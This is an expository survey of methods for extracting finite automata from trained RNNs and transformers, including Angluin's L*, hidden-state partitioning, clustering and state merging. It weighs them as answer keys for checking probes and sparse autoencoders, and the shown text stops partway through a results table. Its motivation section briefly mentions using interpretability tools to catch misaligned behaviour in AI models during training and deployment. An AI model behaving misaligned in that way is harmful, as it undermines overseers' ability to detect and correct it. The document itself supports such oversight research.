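# Using finite automata extracted from neural networks to check interpretability tools

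## Finite automata, interpretability tools and the need for an answer key

A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a fixed number of states. It reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between states by a fixed rule, and gives an answer that depends only on the state in which it stops. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with thousands or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes until the outputs fit a set of examples. A network that does an automaton's job well must still keep track, in some form, of the information the automaton's states record, and researchers have tried since the early 1990s to extract automata from trained networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) connects that early work with the current search for "circuits" inside language models.

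Both belong to interpretability, the study of what networks learn and why they behave as they do. Researchers in this field study activations, the numbers a network computes as it turns a particular input into an output. People can't interpret these numbers just by reading them, so researchers have built tools that translate them into a form people can understand. An automaton that describes a network exactly might serve as an answer key for such tools.

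### Why the tools are hard to check

Nobody knows the true internal variables of a language model, so if a tool labels a pattern of activation "the speaker is being sarcastic", researchers have no answer key to check the label against. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) point out in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* that finding the true features is the reason for using the tool in the first place. Researchers therefore use indirect measures, such as how well a tool's output reconstructs the activations. Makelov and colleagues developed a better measure for one narrow task, in which GPT-2 Small has to identify which of two named people received something. They labelled each prompt by its names and their order, derived a reference set of features from those labels, and compared the tool's features with it. They concede that a reference set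 based on concepts people find salient may undervalue a tool that has found a different workable set.

Judging an explanation by how plausible it sounds is a poor substitute for checking it against an answer key. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The descriptions read well, and the team backed up its case studies with independent methods. But *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a successful rebuild proves only that the text carries enough information to recreate the activation. The text may still be wrong about what the activation does.

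The usual remedy is intervention, which means changing an activation and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. This can refute a bad explanation but cannot show what the tool overlooked. The gap matters in practice because, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team increasingly needs interpretability tools to understand misaligned behaviour in AI models and to catch it during training and deployment.

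### Regular languages and their machines

In formal language theory, a language is a set of strings over an alphabet. A regular language is one that a deterministic finite automaton (DFA) can recognise. A DFA has five parts: a finite set of states, an alphabet, a transition function that gives the next state for each pair of state and symbol, a start state, and a set of accepting states. The DFA accepts a string if it stops in an accepting state after reading the whole string, and otherwise rejects it.

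The running examples are two small machines that read strings of 0s and 1s. One, called parity, accepts strings with an odd number of 1s.

| State | After reading 0 | After reading 1 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even (start) | Even | Odd | Reject |
| Odd | Odd | Even | Accept |

On the string 1101, the machine goes from even to odd and back to even, stays there on the 0, and ends in odd, so it accepts. The modulo-3 counter tracks the remainder when the number of ones is divided by three, and accepts when the remainder is 0.

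| State | After reading 0 | After reading 1 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 0 | 1 | Accept |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | Reject |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | Reject |

A Moore machine is a DFA whose states can carry any output label, not only accept or reject. For example, a modulo-3 Moore machine could output the remainder. This is useful because experimenters train some networks to predict whether a string is in the language, others to predict the current state, and others to list the symbols that may legally come next. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, point out that these tasks all amount to different labellings of an automaton's states.

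Many DFAs recognise the same language, since adding redundant states doesn't change what a DFA accepts. The smallest is called the minimal automaton, and the Myhill–Nerode theorem gives a test for its states: two prefixes share a state exactly when every continuation gets the same answer after both. In the modulo-3 language, for example, the counter rejects both 1 and 11. If we append another 1 to each, it rejects 11 but accepts 111, so the two prefixes belong to different states. The prefixes 1 and 10 get the same answer whatever follows, so they share a state. A language is regular exactly when this test yields finitely many classes of prefix, and the minimal automaton has one state for each class. The minimal automaton is attractive as an answer key because it is unique apart from the names of its states, so two people who work it out correctly will get the same machine.

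In a permutation automaton, no input symbol sends two different states to the same state. Both running examples are permutation automata. The automaton for strings without two consecutive zeros is not, because reading a 1 leads to the same state whether the previous symbol was a 0 or a 1. Permutation automata are demanding tests for a network because different states stay different as the same symbols are read. A single misread 1 puts the parity machine in the wrong state for the rest of the string, unless a second mistake cancels it, and no window of recent symbols is enough to work out the current state.

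A cyclic counter is a permutation automaton that counts a symbol modulo k, so its states form a ring. Parity is the case k = 2. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (2026) explains that the moves of a reversible automaton form a group, and that counting modulo k corresponds to the cyclic group of order k. Here "cyclic" always refers to modular counting, not to the "cyclic languages" of formal language theory, which are closed under rotating and repeating a string. Parity is not a cyclic language in that sense, because it contains 1 but not 11.

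### The networks

A recurrent neural network (RNN) resembles an automaton more than other kinds of neural network do. It holds a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and at each symbol computes a new hidden state from the old one and the symbol: h(t) = g(h(t−1), x(t)). The function g stays the same at every step and corresponds to the automaton's transition function. The RNN then computes an output from the hidden state. Because the hidden state is a point in a continuous space, an RNN computing parity can use more than two points.

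Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, process a string differently. Each position in the string has its own running list of numbers, the residual stream, which starts as a numerical code for the symbol at that position. The network then passes through a series of layers. In each, an attention module brings in information from other positions (in a language model, from earlier ones), and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the numbers at each position separately. Neither module overwrites the stream. Each adds its result to it:

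h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

The stream at any depth is therefore the original code plus everything the modules have added so far, which lets a researcher ask what each module contributed.

A transformer has no step that carries a state from one symbol to the next. Adriaensen and Maene treat the whole pass through the network as a single map from a prefix to a state. For example, *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) constructs a one-layer transformer that simulates a modulo-n counter. Attention adds up the inputs so far, and the MLP reduces the total to its remainder. The network gives the same answers as the counter without updating a state after each symbol, but only up to a chosen string length, because the width it needs grows with that length.

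### The tools

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that a researcher trains to read a chosen variable out of activations. To look for parity, the researcher runs the network on many strings, records the activations after each symbol, labels each record "even" or "odd", and fits a linear formula that predicts the label. The researcher then scores the probe on strings left out of the fitting. A high score shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Abdullah X (2026) warns in *Markovian Circuit Tracing* that a probe can reconstruct information that the network never learned as a separate variable. For example, if the activations merely preserve the last two symbols, a probe can learn to predict whether both were zeros, even if nothing in the network depends on that.

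A probe needs labels from the start. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does without them. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a few active elements, called latents, out of a large dictionary. In the version that Makelov and colleagues use, an activation a yields a list of latent strengths f, and these yield a reconstruction â:

f = ReLU(E(a − c) + b), â = Df + c.

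E and D are tables of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. Each column of D is the direction in activation space that belongs to one latent. Training minimises, summed over many activations,

‖a − â‖² + λ‖f‖₁.

The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The right-hand term adds up the latent strengths and so penalises the use of many latents at once, with λ setting the weight of the penalty. The columns of D have fixed length because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the columns. The formula doesn't refer to states, so for a network that counts modulo 3, a dictionary that splits one state among several latents can score just as well as the hoped-for dictionary of three latents, each active in exactly one state.

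Circuit analysis describes which components of a network compute a behaviour, and how. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a part of the network's computational graph whose nodes are components or features and whose edges are flows of information. The standard example comes from the GPT-2 Small task mentioned above. Given a sentence that begins with Mary and John and ends "John gave a book to", some attention heads (the parallel units of an attention module) detect that John's name occurs twice, others steer attention away from it, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. Researchers commonly judge a circuit successful if it recovers the model's performance on a set of test prompts. Barez and colleagues caution that such a circuit may still trace one real causal path and miss others that perform the same function.

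### Three candidate answer keys

For a network trained on a regular language, one might check an interpretability tool against any of three machines, which are easy to confuse. The target automaton generated or labelled the training data. The extracted automaton is what a researcher infers from the trained network's outputs, its activations or both. The internal state graph consists of the network's distinguishable hidden states and the transitions between them, before anyone merges redundant states.

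Suppose somebody trains a network on parity, but no training string contains more than three ones. The network learns to count ones only up to three, so it answers "odd" for every string with three or more. It also stores the last symbol, which does not affect its answers.

| Answer key | What it describes | States in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Target automaton | The rule behind the labels | 2: even, odd |
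| Extracted automaton (minimal, from answers) | The network's behaviour | 4: no ones, one, two, three or more |
| Internal state graph | The network's hidden states | 7: the four counts, each split by the last symbol where both are possible |

If an SAE produces a latent that is active exactly when the network has read two ones, that latent perfectly matches a state in the extracted automaton. It looks like a failure when compared with the target automaton, because it covers only part of the even state. A latent for "the last symbol was a 1" matches no state in either automaton, but it does track a real variable in the internal state graph. A parity probe may score perfectly on strings like those in training even though this network never learned the parity rule, because the count determines the parity on those strings.

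The target automaton is the easiest answer key to obtain and the only one available before training, but it describes the data, and the network may have learned a different language. The extracted automaton describes the network, but extraction can introduce errors. Adriaensen and Maene observe that when the extracted automaton differs from the target, either the network failed to learn the language or the extraction failed to capture the network. The extracted automaton also omits internal differences that never affect the output. The internal state graph is closest to what the tools examine, but it is the hardest to establish because someone must decide which slightly different activations count as the same state, and that decision itself requires interpretation. For a transformer, the graph's arrows show which hidden state follows which as the string grows, but they don't represent a computation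 that leads from one state to the next.

### Why a hidden Markov model is a different test

Some researchers instead build their test beds from a hidden Markov model (HMM), a random process that moves between hidden states with fixed probabilities and emits a visible symbol from each. X trained small transformers on HMMs with four hidden states and six visible symbols. An HMM also provides an answer key, because the experimenter knows the whole process, including the hidden state at every moment. X could make the states easier or harder to tell apart by varying how much they overlap in the symbols they emit, while keeping the hidden process fixed.

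A DFA and an HMM differ in what a reader of the string can know. In a DFA the prefix determines the state, even if coin flips generated the string, since anyone who has read it can count the ones. An observer of an HMM can usually infer only how probable each hidden state is, and the best available summary is the belief state, the probability distribution over hidden states given the prefix. For example, an HMM might have two hidden states, A and B, that emit a 1 with probability 0.8 and 0.2 respectively, and switch state with probability 0.1 after each symbol. An observer who starts at even odds and sees a 1 raises the probability of A to 0.8, which becomes 0.74 for the next step after allowing for a possible switch. After another 1, the probability for the next step is about 0.84. The two hidden states have already produced three different beliefs (0.5, 0.74 and 0.84), and further symbols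 will produce more.

Tracking the ideal observer's belief about the hidden state helps a network predict such strings, but the network can't determine that state with certainty. A probe that fails to recover the hidden state may therefore be describing the network correctly. With parity or the modulo-3 counter, uncertainty about the state can't explain such a failure, because the ideal observer's belief puts all its weight on one state once the machine and the prefix are given.

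## Extracting an automaton by querying the network

An extracted automaton describes how a network responds to strings, so the most direct way to get one is to feed the network strings and record its answers. But finding the smallest DFA that fits a fixed list of labelled strings is NP-hard, as Adriaensen and Maene point out, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. The problem becomes tractable if the extraction program can choose the strings itself. Dana Angluin showed this in 1987 with the L* algorithm, and most later work on extraction by query builds on it.

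### How L* works

Angluin described a learner that identifies an unknown regular language by querying a teacher. In practice both are programs. For a membership query, the learner submits a string and the teacher reports whether it is in the language. For an equivalence query, the learner submits a whole DFA, and the teacher either confirms that it matches the language or returns a counterexample, a string that the DFA classifies incorrectly.

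The learner keeps the answers in an observation table. Each row is labeled with a prefix and each column with a suffix, and the cell holds the answer for the prefix followed by the suffix. By comparing rows, the learner applies the Myhill–Nerode test for whether two prefixes share a state, but only with the suffixes tried so far. The upper part of the table holds prefixes that stand for states, and the lower part holds those prefixes extended by one symbol, which give the transitions.

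The table must be closed and consistent before the learner can read a DFA off it. It is closed if every row in the lower part also occurs in the upper part. If a row doesn't, some transition leads to a state that the upper part lacks, and the learner moves that row's prefix to the upper part. The table is consistent if, whenever two upper prefixes have the same row, extending both by the same symbol gives equal rows. If the extended rows differ, the two prefixes belong to different states, and the learner adds a suffix that separates them. Once both conditions hold, each distinct row in the upper part becomes a state.

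For the modulo-3 counter, which accepts a string when its number of 1s is divisible by three, the learner starts with the empty string, ε, as its only prefix and its only suffix. It queries ε, 0 and 1, and gets yes, yes and no. The row for 1 is new, so the learner moves 1 to the upper part and queries 10 and 11.

| Part | Prefix | Suffix ε |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | ε | yes |
| Upper | 1 | no |
| Lower | 0 | yes |
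| Lower | 10 | no |
| Lower | 11 | no |

This table is closed and consistent, and it yields an automaton with two states. The automaton stays in the accepting state as long as it reads 0s, moves to the rejecting state at the first 1, and stays there. It therefore accepts the strings that contain no 1s.

The learner proposes this machine, and the teacher returns the counterexample 111, which the counter accepts and the machine rejects. In Angluin's original version, the learner adds the counterexample and all its prefixes to the upper part, so 11 and 111 join ε and 1. The prefixes 1 and 11 have the same row, a single "no". But appending a 1 to each gives 11, which the counter rejects, and 111, which it accepts. This makes the table inconsistent, so the learner adds the suffix 1.

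| Part | Prefix | Suffix ε | Suffix 1 | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | ε | yes | no | 0 |
| Upper | 1 | no | no | 1 |
| Upper | 11 | no | yes | 2 |
| Upper | 111 | yes | no | 0 |
| Lower | 0 | yes | no | 0 |
| Lower | 10 | no | no | 1 |
| Lower | 110 | no | yes | 2 |
| Lower | 1110 | yes | no | 0 |
| Lower | 1111 | no | no | 1 |

There are now three distinct rows, one for each remainder. The row for 111 equals the row for ε, so a 1 leads from remainder 2 back to remainder 0 and the ring closes. The teacher confirms the machine. The whole run has taken fourteen membership queries and two equivalence queries. (The learner never sees the last column, which is only there for the reader.)

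The learner adds the prefixes of the counterexample as well as the counterexample itself, because without them the DFA it builds can be wrong. _A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean_ (Mascherbauer and Aichernig, 2026) gives an example in which the language contains only the string 01 and the upper part of the table holds only ε and 01. The table is closed and consistent, but the resulting DFA has no path to its accepting state, so it rejects 01.

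Mascherbauer and Aichernig wrote L* in Lean, a language that can check proofs about programs, and proved that the running code meets the algorithm's guarantees. They show that a genuine counterexample always makes the table inconsistent, so repairing the table adds at least one state. The learner must eventually stop because it can't have more states than the minimal automaton. The number of queries it needs is moderate. For a version of L* that learns Moore machines, *Componentwise Automata Learning for System Integration (Extended Version)* (2025) gives a bound on the order of ℓn² + n log m for the first kind of query and n for equivalence queries, where ℓ is the size of the alphabet, n the number of states and m the length of the longest counterexample.

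The Lean proof also separates two properties of Angluin's teacher, that it returns only genuine counterexamples and that it never confirms a wrong DFA. If a teacher has only the first property, L* still stops, and its result never has more states than the minimal automaton but may have fewer. In the example, a teacher that tried only strings with at most two 1s would have confirmed the two-state machine.

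### Why a network cannot answer an equivalence query

When a trained network is the teacher, answering a membership query takes one run of the network. An equivalence query is harder to answer because it covers infinitely many strings, and no finite number of runs can confirm that the automaton matches the network on all of them. *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (Okudono, Waga and colleagues, 2019) calls this the greatest challenge in using L* in practice.

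*Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) considers RNNs that assign a weight, such as a probability, to each string. It proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether such an RNN, built with the ReLU function, agrees with a given weighted or probabilistic automaton on every string. The proof relies on an older construction in which an RNN with unlimited numerical precision simulates any computer program by storing the program's whole memory in the digits of a single activation. Real networks have limited precision and therefore finitely many hidden states, but a hidden state of 100 numbers at 32 bits each can take up to 2³²⁰⁰ values, too many to check one by one.

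The simplest substitute is to try random strings and accept the DFA if no disagreement turns up. This would work well for the two-state machine above, because about a third of all ten-symbol strings contain three, six or nine 1s, and the machine is wrong on every one of them. Random testing works badly when disagreements are rare. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1987) compared equivalence queries with random sampling, which opened the question of what passing a random test guarantees about the DFA's fidelity.

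### Searching the hidden space for counterexamples

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used the network's hidden states to guide the search. Their program divides the hidden space into regions and treats each region as a state, which gives a second, rougher DFA to compare with the one L* proposes. To find the transitions, it starts from the network's initial hidden state, feeds in each symbol, and notes which region the new hidden state falls in. It explores onward only from the first hidden state it meets in each region. Earlier researchers had also extracted automata from partitions or clusters of activations, but they fixed the regions in advance. Weiss and colleagues started with the whole space as one region and split it only when they had evidence against the current partition. In an overview of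 the field, Weiss (2021) also credits Mayr and Yovine with applying L* to RNNs in 2018.

The program walks through the two DFAs in parallel and looks for conflicts. If the network and the L* DFA give different answers for a string, that string is a counterexample. A conflict also occurs when two strings land in the same region but reach different states in the L* DFA. Because the L* DFA is minimal, some suffix must separate those states. The program appends this suffix to both strings and runs the network on the extended strings. If the network disagrees with the L* DFA on either one, that extended string is a counterexample. If they agree on both, the region is too coarse. The program then splits the region with a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary as far as possible from the examples on either side, and restarts the walk. A walk without conflicts counts as a confirmation.

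Suppose L* has proposed the two-state machine for the modulo-3 language. The hidden states for ε and 1 are both in the only region, but the machine puts the two strings in different states. The network accepts ε and rejects 1, as the machine does, so the program splits the region. If the hidden state for 11 then falls in the same region as the one for 1, the program finds no conflict, because the machine also puts 1 and 11 in the same state and the network rejects both. The program has already explored that region, so it never tries 111, and it confirms the wrong machine.

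Weiss and colleagues knew that their method could accept very small wrong DFAs, so they gave the program one accepted and one rejected string to check at every equivalence query. They also made the first split much more aggressive. It cuts the space along the ten dimensions in which the conflicting hidden states differ most, which can produce about a thousand regions. The strings 1 and 11 are then much more likely to land in different regions, and if they do, the program goes on to 111.

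The search checks every counterexample against the network before returning it, but Weiss and colleagues say that finding no conflict doesn't prove equivalence. This is the imperfect teacher that Mascherbauer and Aichernig describe, and it makes the errors one-sided. For any two states in the extracted automaton, there is a suffix after which the network's outputs differed, but the automaton may lack states because the search missed a distinction. So if the automaton is used as an answer key and an SAE latent divides one of its states in two, the latent may be tracking something irrelevant to the output, or it may have picked up a real state that the extraction missed.

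### What Weiss and colleagues found

The first tests used the Tomita grammars, seven small languages over 0 and 1 that have served as a benchmark since 1982. One of them is a cyclic counter, which accepts a string when the number of 0s minus the number of 1s is divisible by three. Each language had its own trained RNN with hidden layers of 100 numbers, and the extraction recovered every target automaton in under two seconds. Later tests used random target automata with five or ten states. The extraction finished with exactly the target in 36 of 54 experiments. One extraction stopped at two states, although the target had five. An older method, which Omlin and Giles published in 1996, divides every hidden dimension into equal intervals. On the ten-state languages it failed to produce a complete DFA in 1,000 seconds, and its partial DFAs often had more than 60,000 states.

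Their most striking results came from networks that seemed perfect. One network learned to recognise strings of letters and digits in which 1 to 5 appear in order, and it made no mistakes on 20,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. After 9.5 seconds L* proposed exactly the target automaton. It took another 85 seconds of searching to find that the network accepts "aca11", which isn't in the language, so stopping after a minute would have wrongly suggested that the network had learned the target. After 400 seconds the extracted DFA had 118 states and the search was still finding disagreements.

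A network trained on simple email addresses also scored 100% on its training and test sets, yet it accepted "25.net". L* proposed a 134-state DFA that did little better than chance at reproducing the network's answers on the training set. Weiss and colleagues call such failures "annoyingly frequent", and suspect that no small DFA could represent what this network had learned. L* treats every stray error of the network as part of the language.

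No DFA recognises the language of balanced parentheses, because nesting can go arbitrarily deep, but a DFA can recognise it up to a fixed depth. Each counterexample let L* extend its DFA by one level of nesting. In 400 seconds, the guided search reached depth 8 on both networks tested, whereas random sampling reached depth 2 on one and 3 on the other. The guided search also found an unbalanced string that one of the networks accepts, even though that network classified all of its more than 44,000 training strings correctly.

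Others have since replaced parts of the method. In *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*, Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud divide the hidden space with flat boundaries, which take less computation than support vector machines. In *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Muskardin and Pill ignore the hidden space and derive their test strings from the proposed automaton. This is useful for checking interpretability tools, because the answer key then does not depend on the activations that the tools examine. The dependence is mild even in the original method, where the activations only influence which strings the program tries.

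### Extraction from transformers

L* needs only answers from its teacher, so it can query a transformer as easily as an RNN. The search for counterexamples is harder to adapt, because it relies on a hidden state that the network updates symbol by symbol, and a transformer has no such state. Adriaensen and Maene instead use the activations just before unembedding, the last linear step, which turns activations into output scores. To get the state after one more symbol, their program reruns the transformer on the whole longer string. In automata notation, an RNN acts like the transition function δ(state, symbol), while the transformer acts like the extended function δ̂(start state, prefix), which gives the state reached after the whole prefix.

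They also extend L* from DFAs to Moore machines by letting the cells of the table hold any output label. Richer labels make learning easier. If a network outputs the remainder modulo 3, the prefixes ε, 1 and 11 have different labels under the empty suffix, so L* finds all three states with seven membership queries and no counterexample.

Adriaensen and Maene trained small one-layer transformers on seven languages and report that they recovered the correct machine whenever the transformer had learned the language. Fidelity measures how closely the other machines match their networks. The extraction also revealed a flaw in the common practice of training only on accepted strings. Many automata have a garbage state, a rejecting state that no further symbol can leave. In the language of strings made up only of 1s, for example, a single 0 leads there. Accepted strings never reach this state, so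 the training data contains no examples of it. For three of the languages, the machines extracted from transformers trained this way were exactly the target without its garbage state, so the target automaton would have been the wrong reference for checking interpretability tools on these networks.

The choice of activations has a weakness, however. An RNN's hidden state is all that passes from one symbol to the next, so it must contain everything the network will need later. A transformer's activations just before unembedding don't have to contain all this, because the transformer doesn't use them when it processes a longer string. A transformer that only accepts or rejects could therefore have identical activations there after 1 and after 11, both of which the modulo-3 counter rejects, and still answer 111 correctly. No partition of that space would separate the two prefixes. L* might still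 find the right automaton, since its table contains only answers, but the search would give it little help. Adriaensen and Maene consider the match between states and regions of activation space a key strength of the method. They tested it on networks trained to output the state itself, which can't have this problem.

Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, trained an RNN to imitate a transformer and then applied the method of Weiss and colleagues to the RNN. They trained the RNN to give the same answers as the transformer and to end each string with the same internal vector. They used an RNN because, they argued, a transformer processes all symbols at once and has no real transition from one internal state to the next. The code for a symbol also varies with its position, so there is no fixed one-step rule to explore. On eight of the sixteen languages they tried,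 the extracted automaton agreed with the transformer on every string in the dataset. The table shows one of these eight and four harder cases.

| Language | Transformer agrees with target | Imitator agrees with transformer | Automaton agrees with transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No three 0s in a row | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Nested pairs up to depth 4 | 95.6% | 95.6% | 95.4% |
| 0s minus 1s divisible by 3 | 50.2% | 52.9% | 76.0% |
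| Binary number divisible by 3 | 47.8% | 65.3% | 69.1% |
| Parity | 50.1% | 49.9% | 99.6% |

Adriaensen and Maene object that an automaton obtained in this way describes the imitator, and that the imitator is unnecessary because the transformer already maps each prefix to a state. The objection seems right. A trained transformer always produces the same output for the same string, which is all L* requires. The lack of a one-step rule affects only the search for counterexamples, and running the transformer on whole prefixes solves that problem. Zhang and colleagues did show that matching the internal vectors helps, since agreement for the language in the third row fell from 76% to 51% without it. They also found that languages the transformer had failed to learn produced automata with around 30 states. They took this as a sign that the transformer memorises sequences, but the extra states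 could just as well come from the imitator.

The parity row is even stranger, because if all its figures come from the same strings, the automaton agrees with the transformer on 99.6% of them and the imitator agrees with the transformer on about half. The automaton and the imitator can then agree on only about half the strings, even though the automaton is supposed to describe the imitator. Either the extraction failed and the automaton matched the transformer by luck, or the figures contain an error. In both cases, the 99.6% is not evidence that the method works.

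Even a perfect extraction would not reveal how the network keeps count. An RNN could move around a ring of three hidden states, whereas the construction in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* adds up all the 1s and then takes the total modulo 3. The two give the same answers on strings up to the length the transformer can handle, so L* builds the same table for both. The table shows that the network treats 1 and 11 differently, and that it treats 1 and 1111 alike for every suffix tried. It does not show whether the network stores the remainder, the full count or something else from which it can work out the answer.

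### Networks that output probabilities

A language model outputs probabilities for the next symbol, so a yes-or-no table loses most of its behaviour. Several groups have instead extracted weighted automata, in which each transition carries a number. The weight of a path is the product of its transition numbers, a starting weight and a stopping weight, and the weight of a string is the sum of the weights of all paths that spell it. Probabilistic automata are the special case in which these weights form probability distributions, and Marzouk and de la Higuera note that they are equivalent to hidden Markov models. In a weighted automaton, a prefix leads to a set of weights over all the states rather than to a single state, much like the belief state of an observer watching a hidden Markov model.

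Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav kept one state per prefix when they extended their work to deterministic probabilistic automata. According to Marzouk and de la Higuera, Weiss and colleagues answered the equivalence query by sampling, with a guarantee that holds only for a relaxed notion of equivalence. Okudono and colleagues instead looked for counterexamples by fitting a regression between the RNN's state space and the automaton's, and offered no guarantee.

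Two prefixes rarely give exactly the same probabilities, so without some tolerance almost every prefix would become its own state. But a tolerance, unlike exact equality, can allow more than one way to group prefixes into states. Suppose the tolerance is 0.05 and the network predicts a 1 after three prefixes with probabilities 0.50, 0.54 and 0.58. The second prefix is within tolerance of both the others, but they aren't within tolerance of each other, so it could share a state with either. Two people could therefore correctly extract different automata from the same network.

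## Extracting an automaton from hidden activations

L* can show that a network treats the prefixes 1 and 11 differently, but researchers have to look at the hidden states to find out what the network stores after reading them. This seems straightforward in an RNN, because the next hidden state depends only on the current one and the next symbol, as in an automaton. Researchers run the network on many strings, record the hidden state after every symbol, and note which state follows which. Extraction methods differ mainly in how they decide which slightly different hidden states count as the same automaton state.

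### Cells and clusters

The oldest method divides the hidden space into a grid. Giles, Miller and colleagues (1992) described it in *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks*, and in a companion paper, *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, they tried it on a grammar they had not seen. Each hidden neuron's activation lies between 0 and 1. The program divides this range into q equal intervals, which gives q^N cells for N neurons. It starts from the network's initial hidden state, feeds in each symbol, and records which cell the new hidden state falls in. Each new cell becomes a state of the automaton, and a symbol that leads to a cell already visited becomes a transition to the existing state. A standard minimisation algorithm then removes the redundant states.

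The researcher has to choose q, and the result depends heavily on it. Giles and colleagues therefore repeated the extraction with several values of q and several networks, and kept the minimised DFA that was smallest and appeared most often. For a random ten-state grammar, two networks produced the same ten-state DFA, which matched the target exactly. One of the networks produced it for q = 2, 3 and 4. The other settings mostly gave DFAs with more than 100 states, all of them different.

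That is a success if the aim is to learn the grammar, but less so if the aim is to describe the network. All the networks misclassified some of the 65,535 strings with up to 15 symbols, usually less than 1%. The extracted DFA misclassified none, so it matched the target better than it matched the networks. The selection rule makes this more likely, because what several imperfect networks share is likely to be the target and not their individual errors. An SAE that correctly captured one network's errors would look wrong when checked against such a DFA.

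Omlin and Giles examined the validity of this kind of extraction in 1996. In the same decade, John Kolen objected that the resulting machine may reflect the observer's choice of grid as much as the network. The number of grid cells also grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Even if each neuron's range is split into only two intervals (q = 2), a network with 100 hidden neurons has about 10³⁰ cells. This helps explain why Weiss and colleagues got only partial DFAs, with tens of thousands of states, when they tried the method.

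Clustering uses the recorded hidden states to set the boundaries between groups. The k-means algorithm places k centres among the hidden states, assigns each hidden state to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) studied this kind of extraction in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, and Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) used a version of it as a baseline in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*. In that version, each cluster becomes a state of the automaton, and the cluster containing the network's initial hidden state becomes the start state. A majority vote among the hidden states in a cluster decides whether the state accepts and where each symbol leads. The researcher chooses k, which Merrill and Tsilivis set to 20, and minimisation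 then merges equivalent states. The vote discards minority transitions, so if 60% of the hidden states in a cluster move to one cluster on a 1 and 40% move to another, the automaton includes only the first transition.

These methods assume that the hidden states form clusters. Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026), in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, cite a 1996 proof by Mike Casey that an RNN which robustly learns a regular language must organise its hidden space to correspond to the target automaton. But when they moved from toy grammars to real language data, such as the inflected forms of words, they found that the usual training on yes-or-no answers did not separate the hidden states well. They instead trained the RNN to predict an output symbol at every step, with a penalty that limited how far its weights could stretch the distance between two hidden states. They then applied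 k-means, split any cluster in which the same symbol often led to conflicting results, and minimised the resulting transducer.

The extracted automata were transducers, which write output as they read input. They produced 97.5% of unseen inflected forms correctly in Akan but only 52.6% in Swahili, while handwritten transducers reached 100% in both. These scores don't measure fidelity, because they compare the transducers' output with the correct forms rather than with the RNN's output. The team also trained its networks to make extraction easy, so the results are little evidence of how well extraction works on networks trained without that goal.

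A network may also fail to learn clean states that it could represent. Fishell, Kouteili and Santolucito (2026) prove in *Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning* that a state-space model, a recurrent network with a linear update, can reproduce any Moore machine exactly. They report that models trained from random weights failed to learn the state structure, but they tested only the models' outputs. Their construction also supplies the current state along with each input symbol, which greatly simplifies what the linear update must compute.

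### Merging the states of a tree

Merrill and Tsilivis begin with far too many states and remove the surplus. Their program samples some strings and builds a prefix tree, which has one state for every prefix that occurs in the sample. Each state carries two labels, the network's answer for that prefix and the network's hidden state after reading it. The tree reproduces the network's answers on the sample but accepts nothing outside it. The program then merges two states if the network gives the same answer for both and their hidden states h₁ and h₂ point in nearly the same direction:

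cos(h₁, h₂) > 1 − κ.

Merging states turns branches of the tree into loops. In a tree for parity, merging the state for 11 with the state for the empty string creates a loop of two 1s, so the machine can read strings of any length.

The researcher chooses κ and the sample. For the language that repeats "ab" any number of times, setting κ to 0.5 caused so much merging that the machine accepted only the empty string. At κ = 0.01, the machine was correct but highly redundant, and minimisation reduced it to the correct two states. Minimisation never changes which strings a DFA accepts, so it can remove the redundant states left by too little merging, but it can't correct a machine that accepts the wrong strings because of too much merging. A very low κ is therefore safer.

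Merrill and Tsilivis also give a theoretical reason to trust a small κ. Their RNNs use the tanh function, which keeps activations between −1 and 1. As the weights grow, the activations approach these two extremes, and a network that has reached them has finitely many hidden states and is itself a DFA. Suppose each hidden state, scaled to length one, lies within a distance ε of its extreme version, and the network has d hidden neurons. Then the rule merges only hidden states with the same extreme version, provided that

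√κ < √2 (1/√d − ε).

With their d = 100 and κ = 0.01, the guarantee requires ε to be below about 0.03. They did not measure ε because the method worked without it, so the guarantee may not cover the networks they tested.

The tests used the seven Tomita languages, written here with the letters a and b. The program built its tree from 300 strings of ten symbols, and the table gives the accuracy of the extracted DFAs on 1,000 new strings of up to 50 symbols. The RNNs made no errors, so accuracy and fidelity should be the same here.

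| Language | Accepted strings | States | k-means | State merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only a's | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | "ab" repeated | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | An odd number of a's must be followed by an even number of b's | 4 | 100% | 100% |
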